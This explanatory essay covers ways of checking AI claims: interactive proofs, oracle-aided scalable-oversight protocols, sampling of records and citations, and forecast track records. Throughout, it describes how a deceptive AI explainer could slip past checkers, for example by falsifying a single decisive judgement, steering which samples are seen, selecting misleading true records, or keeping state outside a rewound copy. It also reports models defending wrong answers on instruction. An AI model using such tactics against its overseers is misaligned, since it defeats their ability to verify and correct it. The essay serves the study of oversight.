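The explainer first keeps x as a variable, X. It adds g(X, 0), which is 2X, to g(X, 1), which is 3X + 1, and sends the checker the result, 5X + 1. The checker confirms that the values of this expression at X = 0 and X = 1 add up to the claimed sum. It then draws a random number from 0 to 100, say 10. At X = 10 the expression equals 51, so the explainer must now show that g(10, 0) + g(10, 1) = 51. In the next round, the explainer does the same with y, which leaves a claim about a single value of g that the checker computes itself.

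An explainer that claims the sum is 8 can't send the correct polynomial, 5X + 1, because its values at X = 0 and X = 1 add up to 7. It could send 6X + 1 instead, but two different straight lines meet at most once, and these meet at X = 0. Unless the checker happens to draw 0, the explainer has a new false claim to defend and must lie again in the next round.

| Step | Honest explainer | Explainer that claims 8 |
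|---|---|---|
| First message | 5X + 1 | 6X + 1 |
| Its values at 0 and 1 | 1 + 6 = 7 | 1 + 7 = 8 |
| Its value at the random number 10 | 51 | 61 |
| Second message | 11Y + 20 | 21Y + 20 |
| Its values at 0 and 1 | 20 + 31 = 51 | 20 + 41 = 61 |
| Its value at the random number 7 | 97 | 66 |
| The checker computes g(10, 7) = 97 | accepts | rejects |

The cheat goes undetected only if the checker draws the one unlucky number in either round. The probability of this is at most 2/101, or about 2%, and a larger prime can make it as small as needed. With 100 variables, the sum has about 10^30 terms, but the protocol takes only 100 rounds and the checker still computes g once.

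Sum-check can also verify that *no* setting of its variables makes a long logical formula true, a claim that had no short certificate. Replacing "x and y" with xy and "not x" with 1 − x turns the formula into a polynomial that equals 1 for every setting that makes the formula true and 0 for every other. The sum of this polynomial over all settings is the number of solutions, and the explainer uses sum-check to show that it is 0. (The prime must be larger than the number of settings. Otherwise a nonzero count could look like 0, as a count of 101 would if the prime were 101.) Unlike a certificate, the record of this exchange convinces a third party only if they trust that the checker drew its numbers at random, after each message arrived.

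### What IP = PSPACE promises

In a 1992 paper, Adi Shamir extended this method to prove that two classes of problems, IP and PSPACE, are the same. IP is the class of problems for which a checker with modest computing power, asking random questions, can confirm a true "yes" and will probably reject a false one whatever the explainer does. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a game with a very large board and a limit on the number of moves. Working this out may take longer than the age of the universe, but an explainer who knew that the first player could win would be able to convince a checker who had only a laptop.

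The theorem doesn't limit how much computation the honest explainer may need. In the example with 100 variables, it may have to add up 10^30 terms to write its first message, which AI models can't do. The claim also has to be a precise mathematical statement about a computation, so that the checker has a polynomial to ask about.

Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum reduced the honest explainer's work by designing *doubly efficient* proofs. They arrange a computation in layers, each calculated from the layer below. Sum-check turns a claim about the top layer into a claim about the next one, and so on down to the input, which the checker can read. The explainer does only moderately more work than the computation requires. The checker's work grows with the length of the input and the number of layers, but hardly at all with the number of operations. The checker therefore saves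 an enormous amount of work if a trillion operations fit into a thousand layers, but none if each operation has to wait for the one before, because there are then as many layers as operations. A dishonest explainer would fail even with unlimited computing power.

### An encoding that spreads errors

The PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem, another result of the early 1990s, applies to certificates that the explainer writes down in full. It shows that an explainer can rewrite any NP certificate, such as a setting that makes a formula true, in a somewhat longer form that a checker can test by reading a few randomly chosen bits. The number of bits it reads stays the same however long the certificate is. If the claim is false, the checker will notice at least half the time, whatever the explainer has written.

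The rewriting uses an error-correcting code, which turns short messages into longer ones so that any two different messages end up different in most places. The lines in the sum-check example are a simple case, where the code lists all 101 values of 5X + 1 to encode the pair (5, 1). Changing the 5 to a 6 changes 100 of those values, so checking one at random would almost certainly reveal the change to anyone who knew the right value. In a PCP the checker doesn't know the right values, so its tests compare a few places in the text with one another. A text can pass nearly all of these tests only if it is close to a properly encoded certificate that fits the claim. When the claim is false, no such certificate exists, so any text fails many of the tests, even one made from a proof with a single mistake.

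This only works if the explainer fixes the text before it learns which bits the checker will ask for. Otherwise it could make up each bit to suit the questions so far. The computer scientist Joe Kilian solved this with a cryptographic fingerprint, a short string computed from the whole text. The explainer sends the fingerprint first and can't feasibly find a second text that matches it. Computers on blockchains now use descendants of this method to check strangers' long calculations in a fraction of a second.

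### Computations that consult a person

All of this applies to calculations, but *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) starts from a task that also needs expert judgement. An AI has written a long legal contract, and the AI's developers want to know whether the contract is good enough to reward. In the full procedure, an expert would judge every passage and a program would combine the judgements. Because experts are expensive, the AI does the whole procedure itself and reports the result. The checker wants to confirm that result by asking an expert only a few questions.

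Computer scientists call the expert an *oracle*, meaning something that answers questions but whose inner workings nobody can inspect. A database or a laboratory test can be an oracle too. Sum-check fails when the computation contains an oracle. At the end of the example, the checker used its formula for g to compute g(10, 7), even though x and y were supposed to be only 0 or 1. Suppose instead that g is a physician's judgment of whether the drug is safe for a patient, where x records whether the patient smokes and y whether she has diabetes. The physician can answer for all four combinations of yes and no, but no patient corresponds to x = 10 and y = 7, so the checker has no way to get g(10, 7).

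A theorem *relativizes* if it remains true when everyone involved can consult the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. IP = PSPACE does not relativize. Chen and colleagues report that the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute believes a result about interactive proofs has to relativize to be relevant to AI safety.

A cleverer protocol won't get around this in general. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that no protocol lets a checker verify every oracle-aided computation with much less work than the computation itself, even if the checker can ask many rounds of questions and the cheat has limited computing power. The contract example shows why. Suppose the contract has 1,000 passages and is acceptable only if all of them are, and an expert would reject one. The AI changes that judgement to "fine" and does everything else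 honestly. A checker that puts 50 random passages to an expert has a 5% chance of picking the bad one. An encoding like the one in the PCP theorem doesn't help, because it spreads errors in the calculation, and the AI has calculated correctly from a false judgement.

One approach is to train a second AI to argue against the first and point to the bad passage. Chen and colleagues want to avoid relying on the second AI, because it may also be dishonest.

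### When a few wrong answers don't matter

One solution is to accept only claims about robust computations. A computation is ε-*robust* if its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. To make a false claim about a robust computation, the explainer has to falsify more than that fraction of the answers, so checking answers at random will quickly find a false one. If ε is 10%, the chance that t random samples miss every false answer is at most 0.9^t, which falls below 1% at t = 44. The same 44 samples are enough whether the computation uses a thousand oracle answers or a billion.

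In the paper's fastest protocol for robust computations, the explainer carries out the computation and records every question and answer. It sends the checker a fingerprint of this record, then uses Kilian's method to prove that the computation gives the claimed result with the recorded answers. The checker picks 2/ε entries at random, the explainer reveals them, and the checker puts those questions to the real oracle. The chance of missing every false answer is at most about 14%, and repeating the procedure reduces it further. The calculation and the recorded answers need separate checks because only the calculation has a structure that the checker can exploit.

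Chen and colleagues also have a protocol for an oracle that behaves like a simple polynomial. This protocol needs only one question to the oracle and no robustness. Mathematicians can extend any table of data to such a polynomial, so the protocol could work for a database whose owner is willing to answer questions about points between the entries, but it can't work for the physician.

### Rewinding the explainer

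A fingerprint takes time to compute, and its security depends on unproven assumptions about which problems are hard. Chen and colleagues have versions without cryptography, but the checker's work then grows with the computation. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fingerprint with rewinding, in which the checker returns the AI model to an earlier state, as it could not do with a person.

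The checker saves a copy of the model's state just after the model has computed its encoded record. It asks for one symbol of the record, restores the saved state, and asks for another. The restored model has never received the first question, so it can't adjust its second answer to fit it. The checker can therefore treat the answers as if they came from a text written in advance. The honest explainer's work is proportional to the size of the computation. After a one-time preparation, the checker's work depends almost entirely on ε and the length of the input and output.

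The guarantee holds even against a model with unlimited computing power, but only if the checker can restore the model's entire state. Guan and colleagues stress that it fails if the model can access storage outside the saved state. An AI agent that could write to a file or send a message between questions might keep track of what the checker had asked.

AI may also weaken the assumptions behind cryptography. Guan and colleagues cite recent AI-discovered results, still under review, that would, if correct, refute the exponential time hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how hard satisfiability is. If those results are right, a further result gives a faster way to solve the problem that protects elliptic-curve encryption. Guan and colleagues therefore question whether AI oversight should rest on such assumptions. In a separate test on an ordinary calculation without an oracle, rewinding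 also made the explainer 1.8 to 2.1 times faster than a leading system that uses fingerprints.

In Guan and colleagues' main experiment, the oracle is a small classifier that guesses a handwritten digit from six visible pixels and is right for about 59% of random views. The computation shows the classifier many random views of one image and reports whether more than half of them favour a given digit. The number of views ranged from 256 to 2^26, about 67 million. At every size, the checker consulted the classifier a median of about 76 times, with less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting a false result. The number of consultations doesn't grow with the number of views because it depends only on ε. For a typical image ε was about 0.31, so the probability that 77 samples miss every false answer is at most 0.69^77, or less than one in two trillion.

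For the largest computation, the checker took about an eighth of the time needed to run it directly, while the explainer took about 60 times as long. The benefit would be larger with a slow oracle such as a person, because here the classifier's answers were computed in advance and looking one up took almost no time.

The experiment measured how much work the protocol requires of an honest explainer and its checker, but not whether the protocol is needed. Guan and colleagues point out that for a simple majority vote, a checker could estimate the result without an explainer by sampling about as many views itself. The protocol becomes useful when the computation does something more complicated with the answers or uses them to decide what to ask next, and the experiment included neither case.

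### How many real questions are robust?

Guan and colleagues chose 50 images for which at least an eighth of the answers would have to change to alter the result. They needed all the answers to identify these images, and a real checker doesn't have them. If a vote is 51 to 49, an explainer can reverse it by falsifying 2% of the answers, and a checker that assumed 30% would take far too few samples. For votes, the checker can solve this by refusing any claimed majority below, say, 60%. If the true share is under 50%, the explainer must have falsified more than 10% of the answers to claim 60%, so the checker knows how many samples to take. It will reject some true claims when the vote is close, which reduces completeness but not soundness.

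Chen and colleagues think it is natural to assume robustness when the oracle is a person, because people make mistakes and a result that depended on every judgement wouldn't mean much. They suggest making other tasks robust through redundancy, for example by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

But their own contract example is a hard case, because they require every passage to be correct, so one bad passage makes the whole contract fail. Asking five experts about each of 1,000 passages protects against an expert's random slip. But an explainer that wants to hide the bad passage only has to falsify three of the five answers about it, or 0.06% of all 5,000 answers. With 101 experts per passage, it has to falsify 51 answers out of 101,000, or 0.05%. The fraction stays tiny however many experts the checker adds, and finding a false answer with 99% probability takes thousands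 of samples, more than the contract has passages. The same problem affects "this plan has no hidden flaw" and any other claim that one counterexample would refute. Robustness suits claims about how common something is, such as the share of passages that an expert would approve.

Random sampling can also miss an early error that misdirects the rest of a computation, when later questions depend on earlier answers. Suppose the procedure first asks which country's law governs the contract, and the explainer records the wrong country. The next 999 questions are then about the wrong law, and the explainer can answer them all truthfully. Under Guan and colleagues' definition, only one of the 1,000 answers is false, and a checker who samples 76 at random would miss it more than nine times out of ten.

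Human inconsistency also causes problems, because the theory assumes that an oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. If an expert repeats her earlier judgement 95% of the time, even an honest explainer would get through 76 checks without a mismatch only about 2% of the time. A checker could tolerate some mismatches and take more samples, but this works only if ε is well above the rate at which people disagree with themselves.

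Chen and colleagues say it is an open problem which realistic oversight tasks are robust, and nobody seems to have measured this. Averages, polls and scores built from many small judgements are good candidates for robust tasks. Safety claims often aren't, because they tend to be claims that something never happens.

### Signed answers

The oracle can also stop an explainer from changing a judgement by signing it. A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. In Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, a physician signs each judgement about an employee's medical records, and an AI proves that the signed judgements support the conclusion "fit to work at heights". The employer can check the proof without seeing the records. Even one altered answer would lack a valid signature, so the computation doesn't have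 to be robust. Goldwasser and Kalai (2026), in *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation*, use signatures to build short proofs that the explainer can update as a task goes on and that anyone can check without consulting the oracle.

Signatures would work for the contract, but they wouldn't save the experts any time, because the experts would have to judge and sign all 1,000 passages. When the checker samples instead, the AI can predict what the experts would say about all 1,000, and the experts judge only the few that the checker picks. Signatures are therefore reasonable for a database or a laboratory that issues results anyway, but not when the aim is to spare the experts the work.

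Without signatures, secrecy matters again. Goldwasser and Kalai prove that, under fairly general conditions, no fixed public procedure that queries the oracle only a few times can be sound, even for a plain majority vote. If the explainer can work out which answers the procedure will test, it can tell the truth about those and lie about the rest. Goldwasser and Kalai's proofs for robust computations therefore use a secret key to hide the choice of samples from the explainer.

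### If the experts are wrong

Zhang and colleagues observe that human judgements define what is correct in these protocols. A passed check establishes that the procedure, given the experts' answers, produces the claimed result. If the experts share a blind spot, the result will reflect it.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, considers the assumption that people are wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, and discusses which questions that fraction refers to. People may be right about 99% of the questions they normally meet, but an AI trained to win their approval could steer towards strange questions that mostly fall in the other 1%. A commenter doubted that many arguments could survive such errors. If the fraction refers to all possible questions, people could be wrong about every question that bears on a particular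 problem, since those questions could be a negligible share of the total.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) gives reasons to expect this kind of clustering when AI systems do research. Training pushes models towards errors that reviewers miss, and models that share weights and training data tend to make the same mistakes. Redundancy protects against random errors, but these errors would not be random, so five copies of one model are a poor substitute for five independent experts.

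The checker also needs to know the procedure. In Chen and colleagues' model, the checker has a full description of the computation but is too weak to carry it out. They leave open what to do about tasks that people don't know how to perform. The hospital pharmacists could write down a procedure for averaging blood levels, and an AI could prove that it had followed the procedure, but they couldn't write one for noticing whatever might be wrong with a new drug.

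## When is checking a sample of the claims enough?

Much of the evidence an AI can offer for a claim consists of small facts, such as citations, quotations, patient records or test results, that a person can look up one at a time. The hospital's AI cites 200 patient records to show that clearance there averages only 2.0 litres per hour. Checking one record against the hospital's files might take five minutes and needs no pharmacology, but checking all 200 would take about two working days, so the pharmacists would rather check 20.

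If a fraction e of the records is false, a record picked at random is true with probability 1 − e, and k random picks are all true with probability (1 − e)^k. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore

1 − (1 − e)^k.

If 20 of the 200 records are false, e is 0.1, and 20 checks have about an 88% chance of finding at least one of them. (The formula allows for drawing the same record twice. If all 20 are different, the chance is 89%.) If only one record is false, 20 different checks have a 10% chance of finding it, and the pharmacists would have to check 190 for a 95% chance. A single error is hard to find because it stays in one place in a plain list, whereas the encoding in the PCP theorem spreads it over many.

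A clean sample is therefore good evidence that errors are not very common, but it can easily miss a few. Whether this is enough depends on how the conclusion uses the records. Suppose every patient actually clears 2.5 litres per hour and the AI falsifies records to make the average look like 2.0. If the pharmacists would question any figure below 1.0, the AI can lower each figure by at most 1.5, so it has to falsify at least 67 records. The chance that 20 checks miss all of them is less than one in 3,000.

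But the AI could get the same result from one false number. Somebody has to convert the laboratory machine's readings into milligrams per litre. If the AI's conversion factor is 25% too high, a blood level of 10 looks like 12.5, and a clearance of 2.5 looks like 2.0. All 200 readings could still match the hospital's files. The false conversion factor is a *decisive error*, a single false item on which the whole conclusion depends. The pharmacists should always check the items that could decide the conclusion, and keep random sampling for the records. But they have to recognize which items those are, and a deceptive AI would make the false one look like a technicality.

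### Who picks the sample?

The formula assumes that the AI can't predict which items the checker will pick. If the AI chooses 20 "representative" records for the checker, it can choose 20 true ones. A checker with predictable habits, such as looking up only the first citation on each page, has much the same problem.

As in Freivalds' test, the explainer has to commit first, so the AI must hand over the whole list before the pharmacists choose their sample. The pharmacists should compute the average from that list, then draw the sample and check it against the hospital's own files, because copies supplied by the AI could also be false.

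Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a conference schedule. A language model proposes ten sessions and claims that none of them conflict. Before questioning the model, the organizer writes out all 100 requirements the schedule must meet. In each round, she draws one at random, asks the model to point to the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. If the schedule has one conflict, each draw has a 1 in 100 chance of exposing it, whatever the model writes.

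The organizer may also want to pursue whatever looks suspicious. She can mix such questions with random draws, but only the random draws provide the guarantee, because the model's answers may have steered her other questions away from the conflict. If she carries out 90% of her checks correctly and wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a bad schedule, she needs 332 passed checks when all of them are random, and 1,663 when only one in five is random. Going through the list of 100 requirements once would be far quicker, because her draws often repeat requirements she has already checked. Sampling saves no work here because the schedule, like the contract, fails on a single flaw.

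### When the checker makes mistakes

Zhang and colleagues base their guarantees on the worst case, in which any mistake by the human checker passes a false claim or fails a true one. A single failed check is enough for rejection.

Suppose a pharmacist gets each check right 98% of the time. If 10% of the records are false, each random check exposes a false one with probability 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.098, so the list passes one check with probability at most 0.902. If all the records are true, it passes with probability 0.98. Raising these two passing probabilities to the power of the number of checks gives the following bounds.

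| Number of checks | Chance of accepting a list that is 10% false (at most) | Chance of accepting a true list (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36% | 82% |
| 20 | 13% | 67% |
| 30 | 5% | 55% |
| 50 | 0.6% | 36% |

More checks make a reviewer less likely to accept false claims but also less likely to accept true ones, so the soundness target sets a minimum number of checks and the completeness target sets a maximum. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, each check exposes a false claim 80% of the time and the reviewer gets slightly less reliable as she goes on. With 2 to 11 checks, she accepts fewer than 10% of false claims and at least 80% of true ones. The pharmacist can't meet both targets, because she would need at least 23 checks for soundness and at most 11 for completeness.

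She could meet both requirements if a colleague repeated every failed check before they rejected the list. If their mistakes are independent, the two of them will wrongly fail the same true record only 0.04% of the time. A true list then passes 23 checks with a probability of about 99%, while the chance of accepting the false list stays just under 10%. Repeating the failed checks adds little work because there are few of them.

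The 98% is harder to justify because it has to hold for anything the explainer submits, including accurate records laid out so that people misread them. Zhang and colleagues warn that an average success rate across people or tasks doesn't establish this, and they leave measuring human checkers to future work.

The simulations used only language models. One model answered a multiple-choice question and supported its answer with smaller claims. A second model challenged the weakest part of the support, then accepted or rejected the answer. On GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions, Haiku 4.5 checked the stronger Sonnet 4.6. Haiku accepted 67% of Sonnet's right answers without any revision and 15% of the wrong ones. On 513 harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 25% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones, so its approval was not evidence that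 an answer was right. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better when checking GPT-5.5 on the same 513 questions, accepting 73% of right answers and 37% of wrong ones.

Zhang and colleagues also gave Sonnet the correct answers to the GPQA questions and told it to defend wrong ones. Haiku accepted 6% of these defences. When they also told Sonnet that its checker was a smaller model and instructed it to be convincing, Haiku accepted 9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Nobody tried this on the harder questions, where Haiku was already accepting a third of Sonnet's wrong answers.

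These results suggest that being able to ask for details does little to help a checker that can't judge them. They don't test the theory, because the checking models didn't draw their questions at random or count passed checks towards a threshold.

### What a citation check tests

In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief full of court cases that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about such material. It listed 712 decisions in late December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by November 23, 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, which Charlotin attributes mostly to better AI models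 and tools.

With few exceptions, Charlotin includes a case only if the court found or implied that somebody had relied on such material, so errors that nobody noticed are missing. Most entries from spring 2026 involve invented cases, perhaps partly because courts find those easiest to detect.

An invented legal case is easy to catch because anyone can look it up. The non-profit Free Law Project offers software that compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in its database, so nobody needs to sample. But Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, points out that a lookup shows only that the case exists. Someone still has to read the case carefully to find out whether it supports the lawyer's point.

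In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, a Delaware Court of Chancery case, the plaintiffs filed a brief on January 22, 2026. Five days later the defendants pointed out that it contained invented citations, invented quotations and false statements of law. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the lawyer removed the quotation marks but left the false statements of law. A search for misquoted passages would then find nothing wrong.

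AI research tools make the same kinds of mistake. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on writing research reports with citations to web pages. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims attached to them.

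When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant. A long list of sources would therefore have misled readers who took it as a sign of care, because the reports with the most sources were the least reliable.

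The exact percentages depend on the scoring. Onweller and colleagues used a language model as the judge and counted uncertain cases as unsupported. They also applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in a passage, including some it may not have been meant to support. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports higher citation accuracy from a 2025 benchmark, with 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. On a different benchmark in 2026, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. Newer models may well do better.

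At such error rates, a reader learns very little from finding a bad citation. Even for the best model in Onweller and colleagues' study, ten random checks would find at least one unsupported claim 93% of the time. A reader who rejected every report with a bad citation would reject nearly all of them, including many with correct conclusions. It makes more sense to use the sample to estimate what share of the report's claims are unsupported, and then to read every source the conclusion depends on. A reader who opens the links without reading the sources will learn almost nothing, however many she opens.

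### True records that mislead

The pharmacists could be misled even if they checked all 200 records and found every one genuine. Suppose 2,000 patients at the hospital have taken the drug and their clearance averages 2.5 litres per hour. Because patients vary, the AI can easily find 200 whose clearance averages 2.0.

The pharmacists can detect this by sampling from the hospital's own register of patients, but not by taking more samples from the AI's list. If clearance has a standard deviation of 0.7 litres per hour, the average of 20 random patients will usually fall within about 0.16 of the true 2.5, so an average of 2.0 would look very suspicious. The pharmacists could also set the rule for inclusion themselves, such as including every patient treated between January and June, then draw patients who fit the rule from the register and check whether the AI left any out.

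This requires a complete register that the explainer doesn't control. Lawyers have such a register of later decisions about a case, in commercial databases called citators. If a brief describes a real case accurately but omits that another court has since overturned it, a lawyer can find the omission there. But nobody has a register of all the arguments a brief could have made. Hicks reports that in recent tests even the strongest models sometimes dropped good arguments from earlier filings or conceded points unnecessarily. She writes that catching this takes a lawyer who knows the client and the case.

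### The steps between the claims

Even genuine and representative records may not support the conclusion. Suppose most of the patients were also taking an antibiotic that slows clearance of the drug, and the hospital has since stopped prescribing that antibiotic. The records are still accurate, but the AI's advice assumes that future patients will be similar to past ones, and checking the records can't confirm that.

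The checker can sometimes add the connections between items to the list. In the conference schedule, two sessions may each look fine alone but need the same room at the same time. The organizer's 100 requirements therefore include one for each of the ten sessions and two for each of the 45 pairs, one about rooms and one about speakers. But nobody can list every way the parts of an ordinary argument might fail to fit together.

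In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), Saunders and colleagues at the research organization Ought tested whether people could judge an argument if each person saw only one step. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a true or false claim about it. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims, and supported each of those with short quotations from the review. A second expert chose quotations that undermined the argument. The judges had not read the review. Some saw one smaller claim with its quotations and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others saw the main claim and estimated how likely it was to be true if all the smaller claims were. An argument passed only if every step passed.

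The experiment produced 2,722 judgments on arguments for 24 true claims and 25 false ones. Saunders and colleagues chose the most favourable rule for combining the judgments after seeing the data. Under that rule, the method accepted 10 of the true claims and one of the false ones. Under another reasonable rule, it accepted 9 false claims and rejected 12 true ones. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step. The numbers are too small and depend too much on the rule to show how well the method works in general, but the individual mistakes are informative.

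One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. It was supported by real quotations in which Ebert called the activists "rich kids" and "brats". But the rest of his review made clear that he meant immature adults, one of them a college graduate. The second expert could answer only with quotations of up to 200 characters, but the evidence against the claim was scattered across the review.

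In another case, the main claim was that Ebert was glad a film's political message had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The smaller claims were that he emphasized the film's politics, described the political reaction to it, and was excited that the film was spreading despite the ban. The main claim doesn't follow from these, though it seems to, because he was excited to see the film's artistic treatment of history spread, not its political message. Judges assigned to check this exact step missed the gap. Judges made the same kind of mistake in 8 of the 9 false claims the method accepted.

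Saunders and colleagues suggest longer arguments with simpler steps. That might make gaps easier to see, but it would also give true claims more chances to fail, since every step has to pass. They also suggest letting the second expert object in her own words. She could then have pointed out in a sentence that a piece of evidence was missing, which no quotation from the review could show.

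## When do correct predictions support an explanation the checker cannot follow?

Only someone who understands an argument can see a gap that an objection exposes in it. A hospital's pharmacists may not understand how an AI estimates drug clearance, but they can still compare its predictions for the next 50 patients with the laboratory results.

### How a novice can judge an expert

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice can reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

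Experts' arguments give a novice limited help, because they rest largely on what Goldman calls *esoteric* statements, whose truth she can't judge from her own knowledge. She may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. That is some evidence of expertise, but a well-coached witness can give the same impression.

Other experts' agreement counts as evidence only if they might have noticed a mistake. If a second expert repeats the first one's opinion 80% of the time, whether it is right or wrong, her agreement adds nothing. Credentials also depend on the judgement of other experts. A novice can use evidence of bias to decide whom to be wary of, but an unbiased expert can still be wrong. As an example of bias, Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of reports sponsored by non-profit organizations reached unfavourable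 conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

Goldman thinks an expert's track record "may provide the novice's best source of evidence", because a statement that only experts can judge now may later become one that anyone can check. In 2000, only someone with special knowledge could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. On that day, anyone there will be able to tell. If an astronomer keeps getting such predictions right, the novice can infer that she has some knowledge or method that other people lack, without learning what it is. This evidence doesn't depend on how well she argues or on who vouches for her. Luck is also an unlikely explanation when there are many possible answers, as when a doctor picks an effective medicine from tens of thousands.

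Novices seldom have access to such a record, though. Goldman points out that a juror can't leave the courtroom to research the expert witnesses' past performance. He adds that a few experts with proven records can vouch for the people they train, so novices don't have to test everyone directly.

### Scoring a forecast

Eclipse predictions are either right or wrong, but most forecasts are probabilities. Suppose the AI gives a 70% chance that a patient's blood level will exceed 12 milligrams per litre. Neither outcome would prove the forecast wrong, so the pharmacists need a way to score many such forecasts together.

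The usual method is the Brier score. Each forecast gets a penalty of (q − y)², where q is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the average penalty, so lower is better. If the true chance is 0.7 and the AI forecasts 0.7, its penalty is 0.09 when the event happens and 0.49 when it doesn't. The expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If the AI exaggerates and forecasts 0.9, its penalty is 0.01 or 0.81, and the expected penalty rises to 0.25.

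For any q, the expected penalty is 0.21 + (q − 0.7)², so the AI minimizes it by stating the true chance, 0.7. Statisticians call such a scoring rule *proper*. A rule that used the distance between q and y would not be proper, because stating 0.7 would give an expected penalty of 0.42, while claiming certainty would give only 0.30. Developers who trained a model on that rule would teach it to overstate its confidence.

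Even with a proper scoring rule, luck can hide a difference between forecasters for some time. Suppose the true chance is always 0.7, and one forecaster honestly says 0.7 while another says 0.9. After ten independent questions, the second forecaster will outscore the first about 15% of the time and tie about 23% of the time. After fifty questions, the second is still ahead about 4% of the time.

### How much does a record prove?

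If the AI's true failure rate were 1%, the probability of it getting 300 yes-or-no predictions right in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. So 300 correct predictions without a failure put the failure rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, n correct predictions without a failure put the rate below about 3/n at the same confidence level, so correct predictions for all 50 patients would show only that it is below about 6%.

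The calculation assumes that failures are independent and that the next case comes from the same population as the earlier ones. If all 300 patients were adults, the record puts no limit on the failure rate for children. Courts face a similar problem when a fingerprint examiner's error rate was measured on easier prints than those in the case.

The record must also include every prediction. A swindler can send stock tips to 1,024 people, telling half that a share will rise and the other half that it will fall. He then writes only to those who received the correct tip, and splits them in half again for the next one. After ten rounds, one person will have seen ten correct predictions in a row. An AI could do much the same by making many predictions and showing the checker only the successes, so the checker has to collect all predictions before the results are known.

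Structural biologists have run a test like this since 1994, a competition called CASP. The organizers choose proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not published, and give the teams only the proteins' chemical sequences. Independent assessors then compare the predicted shapes with the measured ones. In 2020, DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 out of 100, where about 90 is comparable to laboratory results. The assessors didn't need to understand how it predicted the shapes. DeepMind hadn't chosen the proteins and couldn't have looked up the answers. But the competition could include only proteins whose shapes laboratories can measure, so the score is not evidence about proteins that have no stable shape.

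Researchers test AI forecasts of world events in a similar way. Questions about past events give quick results, but a model may remember the answers from its training data. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) therefore used questions that appeared after their forecasting model's knowledge cutoff. They tested GPT-5.1, with access to a news search, on 1,587 questions from May to July 2026 from ForecastBench, a benchmark that draws on prediction markets and public datasets. The model's Brier score was 0.152, compared with 0.25 for answering "50%" every time. A further method, described below, improved the model's score to 0.138.

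Yuan and colleagues describe the best AI forecasting systems as competitive with expert human forecasters. As recently as 2023, researchers assumed that GPT-4 was probably worse than people. But the hospital can learn little from a model's average score on such forecasting questions about how well the same model would predict a drug's effects.

### Records that mislead

An AI can build a good record by answering easy questions. If it predicts that every patient's blood level will be between 1 and 100 milligrams per litre, it will probably always be right. The pharmacists should choose the questions themselves and compare the AI's predictions with those from a simple alternative, such as the textbook. At a dose of 300 milligrams, the textbook clearance implies an average level of 10 milligrams per litre and the AI's figure implies 12.5, so measuring patients' levels can show which prediction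 is closer.

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) had 15 models estimate the chances that the next day's return on a stock would fall in various ranges. The models' average Brier scores, where lower is better, were between 0.197 and 0.216. If returns follow a bell curve, a forecaster who gave the same probabilities every day would expect to score about 0.205. The models' scores are therefore weak evidence that they knew anything about the next day, even though they beat the 0.25 for always saying 50%.

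Other predictions take too long to test. If the AI predicts that the lower dose will help patients live longer, the hospital may wait ten years to find out. By then it will probably be using a different model, and the old model's record will be weak evidence of how reliable the new one is. Acting on a prediction can also prevent anyone from testing it. If the AI warns that 300 milligrams will harm a particular patient and the pharmacists reduce her dose, they never find out whether the warning was right.

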